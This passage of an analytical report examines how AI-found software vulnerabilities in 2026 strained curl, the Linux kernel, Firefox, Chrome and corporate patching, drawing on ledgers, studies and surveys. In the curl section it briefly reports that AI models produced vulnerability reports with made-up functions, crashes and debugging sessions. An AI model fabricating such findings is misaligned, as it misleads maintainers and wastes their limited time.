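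The number 217 is accurate but is the wrong measure of repairs. It counts ledger entries marked "fixed", while Anthropic separately counted 629 flaws with a released patch. Cornelißen notes that choosing the lower number makes the record look worse. The patch count rose by 208 between the late-August and November updates, not by 15. The ledger probably lags because Anthropic normally waits 45 days after a patch before publishing the details. VulnCheck itself credits Anthropic with 442 CVEs, about twice the number of flaws the ledger marks as fixed, which also suggests that 217 is too low. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it had something to gain from a striking headline.

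Garrity has better grounds for doubting the "true positive rate", the 94 percent of reviewed findings that the firms confirmed. Anthropic includes duplicates and "won't fix" cases in the rate, so it can rise as duplicates increase, and it covers only the sixth of candidates that a firm has reviewed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the August totals as 5,008 reviewed and 4,576 confirmed. By November, the reviewed total had risen by 1,368 and the confirmed total by 1,433. New reviews alone cannot add more confirmed findings than reviewed ones, so Anthropic must have changed some earlier verdicts or dropped some older findings. It does not explain this in its notes on the update.

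There is a similar problem with severity. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainer had rated, Garrity found in September that Claude called 91.5 percent high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. Anthropic's November figures show much closer agreement. The outside firms matched Claude's exact rating in 88 percent of 1,868 cases, and they gave a high or critical rating to 96 percent of the flaws that Claude had rated that way. But this comparison covers only findings in the ledger, and Anthropic gives priority to reporting serious ones, so a finding that a firm marked down would be less likely to appear. In May, when Anthropic gave results for all the serious-looking findings that people had assessed, only 62 percent were both real and high or critical.

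VulnCheck also argues that the flaws can't be very dangerous, because attackers have used only 2 of the 442. This rate is lower than for CVEs in general, but that could be because the flaws are harmless or because private reports led to patches for dangerous ones before attackers learned of them.

### Schneier's doubts

In June the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it odd that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, and wrote that there was "something fishy about the data". He also objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details. Later updates partly address these complaints. Maintainers have patched more of the flaws, and anyone can now read about some of them and check the hashes. But most entries in the ledger still have no project name, and the changes to the totals show that Anthropic's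 early numbers needed correcting.

Schneier also rejected the common belief that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do, but he gave no evidence in that post. Anthropic had cited several outside results in the model's favour, including a report from the UK's AI Security Institute that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks. However, carrying out attacks is a different skill from finding flaws in code. The November counts don't settle the question either, because they combine Mythos Preview's findings with those of Anthropic's other models.

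Other people and tools are finding some of the same flaws. Garrity's September audit identified 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In one case, the security company AISLE had found a flaw in OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it.

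## curl and the Linux kernel under machine-found reports

AISLE, which found the OpenSSL flaw before Anthropic did, has also found more CVEs in curl than any other company or person. curl, a data-transfer tool, has an estimated thirty billion installations, on devices from phones to cars and televisions. Daniel Stenberg has led the project for almost thirty years and now works with a small team of maintainers. He has described in detail on his blog how the team coped as more and more people used AI models to search its code for flaws.

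### From false reports to accurate ones

In April 2019 curl began paying people who reported real vulnerabilities. Most bad reports took the team only a few minutes, but Stenberg (2024) noted in *curl bug-bounty stats* that a long, polished report of a flaw that doesn't exist can take a long time to disprove. During 2025 language models made such reports easy to write. Stenberg examined one in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a talk from October 2026. The function that supposedly contained the flaw did not exist, and the AI had made up the crash and the debugging session.

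The curl project stopped paying for vulnerability reports on 31 January 2026, hoping that fewer people would send junk. It also moved its reports from HackerOne, a website for handling them, to GitHub. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) called the switch a mistake, and the reports went back to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

False reports to curl nearly stopped, but the total number of reports kept growing. In April curl received a report every 20 hours on average, most of them good, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of 18 April. In October about ten a day arrived for several days in a row, eight times the April rate. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that false AI reports had been "practically gone" since spring, and that every one of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI to some extent. Ending the payments may have helped, but the models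 were also improving. The Linux kernel's security team saw a similar change.

A vulnerability report may accurately describe a bug that poses no security risk. For much of 2026, about 43 percent of curl's vulnerability reports described ordinary bugs. The share was much higher among the 45 suspected vulnerabilities that Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent the project in one email on 5 November. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the team's verdicts on all 45, which replace the partial count of 9 November. Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs at all. In the remaining report, the model described the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

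Of the scanner's 45 reports, 41 identified real problems, but only 11 percent identified vulnerabilities. That rate is below curl's average for the year, although the team had also raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity flaw. Within two weeks the team had dealt with all but eleven of the real problems. Stenberg said the project might leave the programme if the findings stayed so trivial.

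Leaving would have a drawback, because an Anthropic researcher using the same scanner had found curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023. In rare conditions, a malicious server could use the flaw to take over a program that was uploading a file to it. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours on 15 September, cut its release cycle from eight weeks to six and shipped the fix on 14 October. The fix took 29 days, just inside the 30 that Anthropic will allow from January.

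### Why checking takes longer than fixing

In the October talk, Stenberg said that assessing a report takes hours to days, while the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw. In the image library, for example, the fix is one line that checks a multiplication, but first the maintainer has to run the attached picture file, see whether another part of the library already rejects such large pictures, and judge whether a real app would ever open one. *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) lists the rest of the work on a confirmed flaw, which includes finding out when the mistake entered the code, writing a detailed public notice and corresponding with the finder.

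Better reports take longer to assess. A maintainer can reject a report about a made-up function after one search of the code. When a report is technically correct, the maintainer has to decide whether the problem matters, and AI models are poor at judging this. Stenberg describes reports in which a model combined curl's options in a sequence that nobody is likely to use, or found an error that any developer would notice at once. The reports are repetitive and run to hundreds of lines, and several people with the same tools may report the same flaw. Most reports now include a working demonstration of the problem, so AI has made that part of the work easier.

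Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a program with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, checking them would cost $128,000 in engineers' time, about 400 times as much as the scan. The half hour is an assumption, but it is short compared with the time the curl project spends on each report.

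### What curl gave up to keep pace

The curl team normally fixes a confirmed vulnerability in the next release. By mid-November it had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, whereas its total of security fixes since the 1990s was 215 in early September. In his letter of 9 October, Stenberg counted 24 awaiting publication, a record for one release. curl's backlog is therefore mostly reports that nobody has assessed yet, while thousands of the flaws reported from Anthropic's open-source scan have no known patch.

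The curl team kept up with vulnerability reports by giving up feature work and rest. In July it stopped accepting reports for a month, and the maintainers caught up on features and rested. Stenberg considered the pause one of the project's best decisions. No emergency occurred, and the team later brought its queue of ordinary issues and code changes back to normal. When the team began accepting reports again in August, he could not yet say whether attackers had benefited from the pause.

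In October the curl maintainers felt overloaded again. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, announced that from 26 October people should report flaws of low or medium severity on a public page. Over 90 percent of submissions in recent years had been below high severity, so most curl flaws no longer have a disclosure window. Outsiders can now help judge reports and check fixes, but attackers can also read about a flaw before the patch is released, a risk Stenberg accepted for less serious flaws. He also conceded that each report takes as much work as before, so the change helps only if enough outsiders join in.

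### The Linux kernel before and after AI

The Linux kernel is the core of the Linux operating system, which runs most web servers and, in modified form, Android phones. Its developers were receiving reports of machine-found bugs long before language models could read code. Since 2017 Google has run syzbot, an automatic tester that sends the kernel random sequences of requests on many virtual machines. When the kernel crashes or a built-in checker detects a memory error, syzbot tries to produce a short program that reproduces the problem. It then emails the responsible developers and lists the report on a public website.

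By early 2025 developers had fixed about 6,000 of syzbot's reports, but more than 1,000 were still open. Developers or syzbot had closed thousands more as invalid, often because the crash had stopped happening. As with curl's reports, someone has to work out whether each open report is a vulnerability.

AI has added to the reports that the Linux kernel's security team receives. In *Significant raise of kernel security vulnerability reports*, a member of the team writes that it used to get two or three reports a week. That rose to about ten a week, with false AI reports making up the increase, and then to between five and ten a day in early 2026. Most of the new ones were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers. By May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads it, found the security mailing list "almost unmanageable", partly because different people kept reporting the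 same bugs. In The Register's *Linux security mailing list 'almost unmanageable'*, he asks people who find a bug with AI to write a patch as well.

In September, CVEs per kernel release were approaching 2,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*, and maintainers described themselves as "completely overwhelmed". The kernel's developers assign CVEs freely to bugs they have fixed, so a high count means they are repairing many bugs. But the fixes also make work for everyone who supplies or runs Linux. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, responded by moving its kernel updates to a two-week cycle. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) quotes the company's aim of offering a mitigation, where a safe one exists, within 24 to 48 hours of a flaw becoming public.

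The share of the kernel's growth that comes from AI is uncertain. According to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo*, Torvalds in August attributed the unusually large number of late fixes to reviews by AI tools, though people were still writing the patches. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest* that developers can label changes made with AI help, so someone could count them, but nobody had.

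In November Torvalds suggested that the flood might have peaked. Alexei Starovoitov, who leads work on BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small programs in a protected space, had told him that BPF fixes were arriving faster than new reports. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) quotes Torvalds's reply that this "sounds lovely if true". He thought most other areas had not reached that point.

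The BPF news matches what Faghani's model predicts when finders use up old flaws faster than developers add new ones. But it is one developer's account of one part of the kernel, and a lull in reports could also mean that finders have turned to other code. The fixes also have to be reviewed, which creates another queue. In the same week, Lorenzo Stoakes, a kernel developer at the chip designer Arm, said he would stop reviewing most code outside the areas he maintains. AI-generated changes had grown from one a week to half of what he reviewed.

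### Whether AI can write the fixes

If AI models could write reliable patches, fixing flaws might catch up with finding them, though people would still have to review the patches. The US military research agency DARPA tested automated patching in its AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems to find and patch flaws without human help. In the final, in August 2025, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source software and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and patched 11. The average task cost about $152.

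The systems patched 80 percent of the planted flaws they found but 61 percent of the 18 others, which is a small sample. The contest also left out much of the work that a volunteer does, such as persuading a maintainer that a bug matters and supporting old versions for years.

Newer research systems do about as well on standard tests, where they produce "plausible" patches for more than 80 percent of flaws in C and C++ programs. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) explains that a patch is plausible if it stops the original demonstration from working and the program still passes its existing tests. A plausible patch may still be wrong. For example, a patch to the image library that refused only pictures exactly 65,536 pixels wide would stop the attacker's file and probably pass the existing tests, but the attacker could use a picture 65,537 pixels wide instead. The standard tests also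 use bugs that people have already located and can reproduce, which are the easiest to fix.

Evidence from working projects suggests that AI patches are useful but unreliable. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, has said that he gave a model a very simple request for problems and fixes and got 60 patches. About two-thirds were right, though they needed tidying and better explanations, and the rest were wrong but pointed to something that needed attention. Many of Anthropic's 45 findings on curl came with a suggested patch. A few were almost exactly what the project needed, but more often a person had to work out the fix. curl also received so many code changes of uneven quality from AI tools that the project now limits each contributor to two open at a time. In his letter of 24 October, Stenberg says he suspects that some contributors don't understand the changes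 they submit.

Human patches can be wrong too. Stenberg says that whenever curl publishes a set of flaws and fixes, many researchers use AI models to look for similar mistakes or gaps in the fixes. This puts more pressure on maintainers but probably catches incomplete fixes sooner. A similar check before release could make AI-written patches more trustworthy, if maintainers had time to act on the results.

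### The work that remains after the patch is written

Sistany, an independent researcher, argues that better patch-writing will not close the gap between finding flaws and fixing them, because writing the patch is usually not the slow step. Developers also have to find what else in the program depends on the changed code, test that nothing has broken, carry the fix to older versions they still support, and schedule a release. Customers then have to upgrade. Some patches are hard to write, such as those for flaws in a program's overall design, but Sistany thinks AI is furthest from handling those.

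If AI fixes the easy flaws first, the remaining ones will be harder on average. Sistany expects many of these to be the ones attackers value most, since a mistake in a program's basic design can expose everything built on it. But this is only a tendency, and Sistany gives the counterexample of a memory error in code that reads untrusted files, which is easy to fix but valuable to attackers. The image library's flaw is of this kind, so an AI that fixed only simple mistakes could still remove dangerous ones.

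Sistany draws two conclusions. The weaker is that improvements in repair have not yet made up for improvements in discovery. The evidence is that organisations install patches slowly, though Sistany admits that installing patches is a different job from writing them. The stronger conclusion is that improvements in repair cannot make up for improvements in discovery while the slow steps are those other than writing the patch. Sistany knows of no published breakdown of costs that would settle this, and says the argument fails if writing the patch turns out to be the main expense.

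A survey of 308 people who work on security gives the argument some support. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) reports that their most common reason for putting off fixes was the risk of breaking something, at 28 percent, ahead of lack of time at 22 percent. The article's author runs a company that helped pay for the survey, and the answers explain why people delay fixes but not how much effort each step takes.

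curl's experience supports only part of the argument. Writing the patch is indeed rarely the slow step there, but most of the delay comes earlier, in deciding whether the report describes a vulnerability. Carrying fixes to older versions, or backporting, was manageable. Stenberg copied the fixes for all 24 October flaws into three older versions in one week. He knows the code as well as anyone, though, and customers pay for those versions.

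Projects without such a person can end up with backport gaps, which are flaws that maintainers have fixed in the main code but not in the version people use. Suppose the image library's maintainer adds the missing check to the main code, where developers work on the next version, but forgets to copy it to version 2.3, which everyone downloads. Attackers can then read the patch while every user is still vulnerable.

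Roi Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, searches popular open-source projects for security fixes that were never copied to older supported releases. In Bressers (2026), *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, he says his searches have returned thousands of results. He doesn't say how many he has confirmed, and his employer sells security products. In most cases he has seen, the maintainers knew they were fixing a vulnerability, and the change often named the security notice. They either had no automatic process for copying fixes to releases or didn't use the one they had. Only the maintainers know which versions they still support, so outsiders cannot easily copy the fixes for them.

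Missing backports show that a correct patch can exist without protecting anyone, as Sistany argues. They are weaker evidence that backporting takes a lot of work, because many of these fixes seem to be missing through oversight. Nisimi's scans also suggest that if outsiders can find thousands of missing backports with a tool, maintainers could run a similar check on their own projects before each release.

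## Firefox and other large vendors

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, probably more than in all of 2025, when it fixed 20 to 30 a month. The curl team had far fewer flaws to fix and still had to stop taking reports for a month. Mozilla has far more people than curl, but it also organised the work differently. Its record is the strongest evidence that repair can keep pace when AI models speed up discovery.

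The surge began in February, when Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4.6 search nearly 6,000 of Firefox's source files. Within twenty minutes the model reported its first flaw, in which the browser keeps using memory after releasing it. By the time three researchers had checked and reported that flaw, the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla then asked Anthropic to send all its findings in bulk without checking them first. Anthropic sent 112 reports, of which 22 described vulnerabilities, 14 of them high in severity.

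Mozilla fixed most of the reported problems in Firefox 148, released on 24 February. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) quotes Mozilla's Brian Grinstead, who said the company "did mobilize as sort of an incident response", with several engineering teams checking findings and writing patches.

### How Mozilla turns a suspected flaw into a fix

Mozilla had tried AI models on Firefox's code before, but early ones such as GPT-4 only read the code and raised too many false alarms. After February it built a new system, which Grinstead and two colleagues describe in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. The system gives a model one file to search and tells it that the file contains a bug. The model forms a guess, writes a test case meant to trigger the bug, and runs it in Firefox. If the test case doesn't trigger the bug, the model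 revises or drops its guess. Mozilla then discards working test cases for bugs it already knows about. Engineers judge how serious the remaining bugs are, write and review the patches, test them and schedule them for a release.

If Mozilla searched the image library this way, the model might flag the multiplication as a possible flaw, build an oversized picture and open it. A memory checker would then report that the library had written past the end of its allocated memory. If another part of the library rejected the picture first, no error would occur and no engineer would have to read a report.

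With the test case, engineers need little further work to confirm a flaw. Mozilla also doesn't determine whether an attacker could really use the flaw, a step that takes the curl team hours or days. It rates a bug by the kind of crash it causes and assumes that attackers could exploit any serious memory error if they tried hard enough. Some of the resulting fixes probably prevent no real attack, but engineers can use the time saved to find and fix more flaws.

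The 423 fixes in April included 271 in Firefox 150 for bugs that Mythos Preview had found. Outsiders reported another 41 bugs, and Mozilla found the other 111 itself. About a third of those 111 were found with Mythos Preview but fixed in other releases, a third were found with other models, and a third with older methods such as feeding the browser random input until it crashes. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Even a high-severity bug is not usually enough on its own to take over a computer, because Firefox runs each website's code in a sandbox, a restricted process with little access to the rest of the machine.

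More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and others triaged bugs, tested fixes and managed releases. Mozilla says this took "a lot of work and long days". It publishes how many bugs it fixed but not how many are waiting, so outsiders can't compare its queue with the one for Anthropic's open-source scan.

### Firefox since April

Mozilla has released new versions of Firefox more often since September so that fixes reach users sooner, according to Braun and Kerschbaumer's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (2026). News Wire's *Firefox 159 scroll-driven animations and 167 security fixes* (2026) reports 167 fixes in the version of 27 October. That is well below the April total, but it covers a single version in a faster cycle and is still more than five times what Mozilla used to fix in a month.

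The number of Firefox CVEs is a poor guide to this trend. In April Mozilla grouped 316 bugs it had found itself under three CVE numbers. It now publishes a separate advisory for each bug because it expects the CVE Program's numbering rules to change, so its CVE total would jump even if it fixed the same number of bugs. Braun and Kerschbaumer point out that vendors don't have to assign CVEs to flaws they find themselves.

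The Firefox team now spends 27 percent of its engineering effort on fixing security flaws, up from about 10 percent a year earlier, according to 何 (2026), in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*. This Taiwanese news article credits unnamed foreign media, so the figure is less certain than Mozilla's own counts. If it is right, and the team is about the same size as before, engineers are doing 2.7 times as much security work and producing more than five times as many fixes, so each fix takes about half the effort it used to. The share of effort left for other work has fallen from about 90 percent to 73 percent, and another 2.7-fold rise in the security share would cut it to 27 percent.

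Ajit Varma, who runs Firefox, is fairly optimistic because he thinks AI is letting his engineers patch flaws before attackers use them. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, is more worried about how quickly companies are making repairs. IANS's *Race to fix AI-exposed security flaws risks more outages, warns Microsoft* (2026) reports that he advised preparing for months of possible disruption, since companies in a hurry sometimes have less time to test changes before installing them.

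### Chrome's fix counts

Google has seen a similar jump in Chrome. In *Stronger with every update* (2026), the Chrome security team reports fixing 1,072 security bugs in versions 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. Those earlier versions averaged fewer than 47 fixes each, compared with 536 for the two new ones. The numbers have stayed high since, with 370 security fixes listed for a July update to Chrome 151 (Google, 2026) and 327 for Chrome 152 in August (Google, 2026).

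The Chrome team says it takes one to two days to triage a flaw, fix it, test the fix and release it. Much of the early work is automated, as the team explains in The Chromium Projects' *Quarterly Updates* (2026). Software reproduces each incoming report on isolated machines, AI tools estimate the flaw's severity, and the report goes to the right developers. Google also uses AI to draft possible fixes. An AI agent searches Chrome's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages, and tests its own findings so that it reports only real bugs.

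Some flaws take much longer than two days. The July notes for Chrome 151 include a critical flaw that Google itself had reported on 18 May, at least six weeks earlier. A fix also doesn't protect users until they restart the browser, and Google says this wait can add significantly to the risk. Google is working on a way to replace parts of Chrome while the browser is running.

### Removing a whole class of flaws

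Most of these fixes remove one flaw each, but some changes to a program block every flaw of a certain kind. Mozilla made one such change to stop attackers from escaping Firefox's sandbox.

In JavaScript, objects inherit properties from shared templates called prototypes. Suppose a privileged part of the browser checks whether an object has permission to read files. If the object has no such setting, the browser checks its prototype. An attacker who can add "may read files: yes" to the prototype changes the answer for every object that inherits this setting. Security researchers had sent Mozilla several reports of sandbox escapes that used this trick, known as prototype pollution.

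Mozilla froze these prototypes by default, so that code can no longer alter them, rather than patching each weak spot as reports came in. When its engineers later read the logs of their AI searches, they found many attempts to escape the sandbox by altering prototypes, all of which had failed.

In Faghani's equations, such a change lowers the stock of hidden flaws, *U*, without adding to the backlog, because it makes flaws harmless before anyone finds them. It also lowers *η*, the rate at which developers add flaws, since new mistakes of that kind are harmless too.

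Google is making changes of this kind to Chrome, and two of them would stop the image library's flaw. One adds checks to the calculations that decide how much memory to set aside, to catch a product that is too large. The other rewrites image-handling code in Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors. Chrome has used Rust code to read PNG images since version 139, in 2025. Google is also converting older code so that each reference to a block of memory carries the block's length, which the program can check. About 97 percent of Chrome's own code now passes a strict test for this.

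These changes are slow and have drawbacks. Most of Chrome is still in C++, which allows memory errors, and the browser includes about 1,700 components from other projects. In one part of the browser, Google is giving up some speed in the hope of blocking up to 90 percent of errors in which the program uses memory it has already released. It expects the benefit of adding more such checks to diminish within a few years. Developers also have to recognise a class of flaws before they can remove it, and Mythos Preview found its 271 bugs after Mozilla had frozen the prototypes.

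### Firms with and without Mythos Preview

Mozilla and Google are describing their own work, so independent evidence is useful. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, used public records to look for signs that flaws were being found faster than they were fixed. The study covers the twelve organisations Anthropic named when it launched Project Glasswing, including Google, Microsoft and Apple, and IBM, which joined in May. Mozilla also had the model but is not among the thirteen. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, because Anthropic bars companies under Chinese control from using its models.

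For each firm in each month from October 2025 to September 2026, Mosk estimated this equation:

log(1 + *N*) = firm effect + month effect + *β* × access

Here *N* is the number of flaws in the firm's products that became public that month, and access is 1 if the firm had Mythos Preview and 0 otherwise. The firm effect accounts for some firms always disclosing more than others, and the month effect accounts for changes that affect every firm. *β* then measures how much more disclosures grew at the firms with access.

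Mosk's estimate of *β* is 0.784, which means access multiplied disclosures by about 2.2. The average firm with access had disclosed 29 flaws a month and now disclosed about 36 more. Disclosures of high-impact flaws grew slightly faster, to about two and a half times their earlier level, so the extra flaws were not mostly trivial. Mosk found no effect when repeating the test with a made-up launch date a year earlier.

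The size of the rise depends on the comparison group. The Chinese firms averaged only about 0.6 flaws a month and follow stricter national rules on disclosure. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, over a shorter period that ended in May, the rise was about 40 percent and less certain. The firms' own security teams went from finding about 4 flaws a month to 32, but this increase accounts for only about a third of the growth. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled. Independent researchers did not have Mythos Preview, so publicly available models probably explain some of the growth.

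Mosk used records from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to vendors and publishes them once a fix is out, to test whether fixing had slowed. Compared with other vendors, those with Mythos Preview probably became somewhat faster, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. Linux distributions, which package software for users, still took a median of one day to ship fixes for these firms' flaws.

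This is good evidence against a large slowdown, but only for flaws that vendors had fixed and disclosed. Anthropic's two-week average had the same limitation. The data are also too limited to show whether vendors met deadlines. Before the launch, the firms with access fixed 28 percent of Zero Day Initiative reports within 90 days. Mosk's results are consistent with a change in that share anywhere from a fall of 28 percentage points to a rise of 55.

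Mosk warns that there may be a hidden backlog. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about the first month, while the study implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month. The first figure covers about fifty organisations and the second covers thirteen, and firms can fix flaws without publishing them. Even so, the difference is large enough that many flaws were probably waiting for a fix. Anthropic also chose the firms, and most are large companies with big security teams, so smaller ones might not cope as well.

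Smaller vendors may also be getting more reports as a result. After the launch, outside researchers who had worked only on the thirteen firms' software reported 57 percent fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other vendors' software, compared with researchers who had not worked on the thirteen firms' software. Some of the fall may be due to an earlier trend. The shift helps other vendors learn of their flaws, but they have to triage and fix them with fewer resources than the thirteen firms have.

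After the launch, the share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points from 1.4 percent, relative to the Chinese firms. But the number of exploited flaws did not change. For example, if attackers use 7 of the 350 flaws that a group of firms disclose one month and 7 of 600 the next, the share falls from 2 percent to 1.2 percent although attackers use just as many flaws. Mosk calls the fall "suggestive rather than established", and the numbers are too small to rule out an increase in attacks short of a doubling. The study also has no data on whether users installed the patches.

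### Whether the flaws will run out

Fixing would become much easier if finders were using up a limited stock of flaws, as Mozilla believes they are. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla's April statement that "the defects are finite" and its prediction that defenders can now find them all. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, argued that attackers gain when people can find flaws that machines can't, because an attacker can spend months looking for one. If machines can find everything a skilled person can, defenders have a chance to find the flaws first.

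Any program has a finite number of flaws at a given moment, but it is less clear whether finding some makes the rest noticeably rarer, and how fast developers add more. Eric Rescorla, who later held Holley's job at Mozilla, examined this in a 2004 paper, *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* Using records from the forerunner of the National Vulnerability Database, he could not show that people find fewer flaws in a program as it ages. If a program has so many flaws that finding some hardly reduces the total, an attacker is unlikely to find the same one a defender has just fixed, so the fix prevents few attacks. Publishing the flaw may even do harm by alerting attackers too early.

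Two years later, in *Milk or Wine*, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found evidence that the number of undiscovered flaws in software does fall over time, though slowly. They studied seven and a half years of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, and worked out when each reported flaw had entered the code. Of these flaws, 62 percent had been there since the first version they studied. Reports of these old flaws became less frequent, but the median flaw took at least 2.6 years to be found. At that pace, finding 90 percent of the old flaws would take more than eight years.

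Mosk's results don't settle Rescorla's doubt. Attackers did not seem to be using the extra flaws that firms found, and the number of zero-days in those firms' products had not fallen. But before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used in those months, so any benefit would take time to appear. Rescorla's argument is also weaker now that attackers have AI models and are more likely to find the same flaws as defenders.

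AI models search much faster than the people who studied OpenBSD, but newer models also find flaws that older ones missed. The table shows what three models found in Firefox. The last row comes from EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

| Model | Results announced or fixed | Vulnerabilities | Rated high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 22 | 14 |
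| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 271 | 180 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | November 2026 | 81 | 81 |

Two months after Claude Opus 4.6's results in February, Mythos Preview had found 180 more serious flaws in Firefox, though the earlier results might have suggested that few were left. A model that stops finding flaws may therefore have reached the limit of its ability while there are still flaws to find. The lower number for GPT-6 Cyber is what one would expect if fewer flaws remained, but nobody has published how much effort went into each search. Mozilla said in the spring that it had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs. Some of those it had found were 15 or 20 years old.

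The overlap between finders also helps estimate how many flaws a program has. Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking a catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next catch. In the same way, if two people independently find 100 flaws each in a program and 50 are the same, the program probably has about 200 flaws of the kind they can find. If only 10 are the same, it has about 1,000. Finders often report the same flaws to curl and the Linux kernel, which suggests that current models can find only a limited number. But people who use the same models are not independent, so this method would underestimate that number, and a better model would find more flaws.

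Developers also keep adding flaws. Google says that scanning all of Chrome can't keep pace with the changes to its code, so AI models now check each change before it is final. Mozilla planned to do the same for Firefox. Old code can also become dangerous when someone changes a different part of the program. Suppose the image library were safe only because the photo app that uses it rejected very large pictures. If the app's developers removed that limit, attackers could exploit a multiplication mistake in the library that had been harmless for years.

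The drop from 423 Firefox fixes in April to 167 in one October version could mean that the flaws are running out, or only that each version now covers less time. A better test would be to find out when each flaw entered the code, as Ozment and Schechter did. If Mozilla is right, fixes to old code should become rarer even if fixes to new code do not. Mozilla publishes its reports of fixed bugs after most users have updated, so outsiders could run this test.

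## Installing patches in companies and public bodies

A patch doesn't protect a computer until it is installed. Firefox updates itself on most people's machines, but companies and public bodies have to update much of their software themselves, on machines that other work depends on, and attackers can study the patch in the meantime.

### What holds up a patch

When the company with 3,000 laptops learns that the image library has a patch, its IT staff first have to find every copy. The library may be inside a photo app, a document scanner's software and a website that an outside firm runs. Many organisations don't have a good list of what they own. In IBM's *The state of vulnerability management in the cloud and on-premises*, 55 percent of survey respondents blamed delays on the lack of a shared view of equipment and software across security and IT teams, and 58 percent blamed an inability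 to track whether patching was happening on time.

Next the staff test the new version on a few laptops, in case it stops another program from working. Then they need permission to interrupt people's work. A laptop can restart over lunch, but a bank's payment server may be able to go offline for only a few hours a month. In the same survey, 58 percent said their organisations would not tolerate the downtime that patching required. The security team often doesn't run the machines itself. Ponemon Institute's *Costs and Consequences of Gaps in Vulnerability Response* (2020) found that 88 percent of respondents had to coordinate with other teams, which delayed patches by 12 days on average.

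Some computers never get a patch. The computer that controls a factory machine may run an operating system whose maker stopped updating it years ago, and a newer system might not work with the machine. The factory can then only apply a mitigation, such as disconnecting the computer from the internet.

If an outside firm runs the vulnerable software, the company has to wait for that firm to fix it. According to the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, a yearly study by the US telecoms company Verizon, third parties such as suppliers played a part in 48 percent of breaches, up 60 percent from the year before. Only 23 percent of the third parties had fully repaired cloud accounts that lacked properly secured multifactor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Fixing half of the weak passwords and badly set permissions took almost eight months. These repairs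 need no patch, so suppliers can be slow even when the fix is simple.

### Verizon's figures for 2025

Verizon also measured how organisations dealt with flaws in the KEV catalogue, which lists flaws that attackers have already used. In 2025 organisations fully fixed 26 percent of them, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time to fix a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43. Sistany adds that the share organisations had not touched rose from 12 to 16 percent, which means they had partly fixed the remaining 58 percent.

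The median organisation had 16 of these flaws to patch, up from 11, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* (2026). Each flaw can be on thousands of machines. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon blames the slower repair on the growing number of flaws. Over the same period, vulnerabilities became the most common way for attackers to get in, accounting for 31 percent of breaches, up from 20 percent. Stolen passwords and other credentials fell to 13 percent.

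Verizon says the report covers incidents between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview five months after that period ended, so the 2026 surge in AI-assisted searching for flaws can't explain the decline.

The patching figures cover more than 13,000 organisations. Some of the data came from companies that sell vulnerability scanning, including Qualys and, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), Tenable. Most of the organisations in the sample therefore probably pay for scanning, and they are likely to patch better than those that don't. Scanning data also leave out machines that their owners forgot to include.

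Like Anthropic's two-week average, the median of 43 days almost certainly leaves out flaws that organisations never finished fixing. If an organisation gave up on its slowest repairs, its median would therefore fall even though it fixed fewer flaws.

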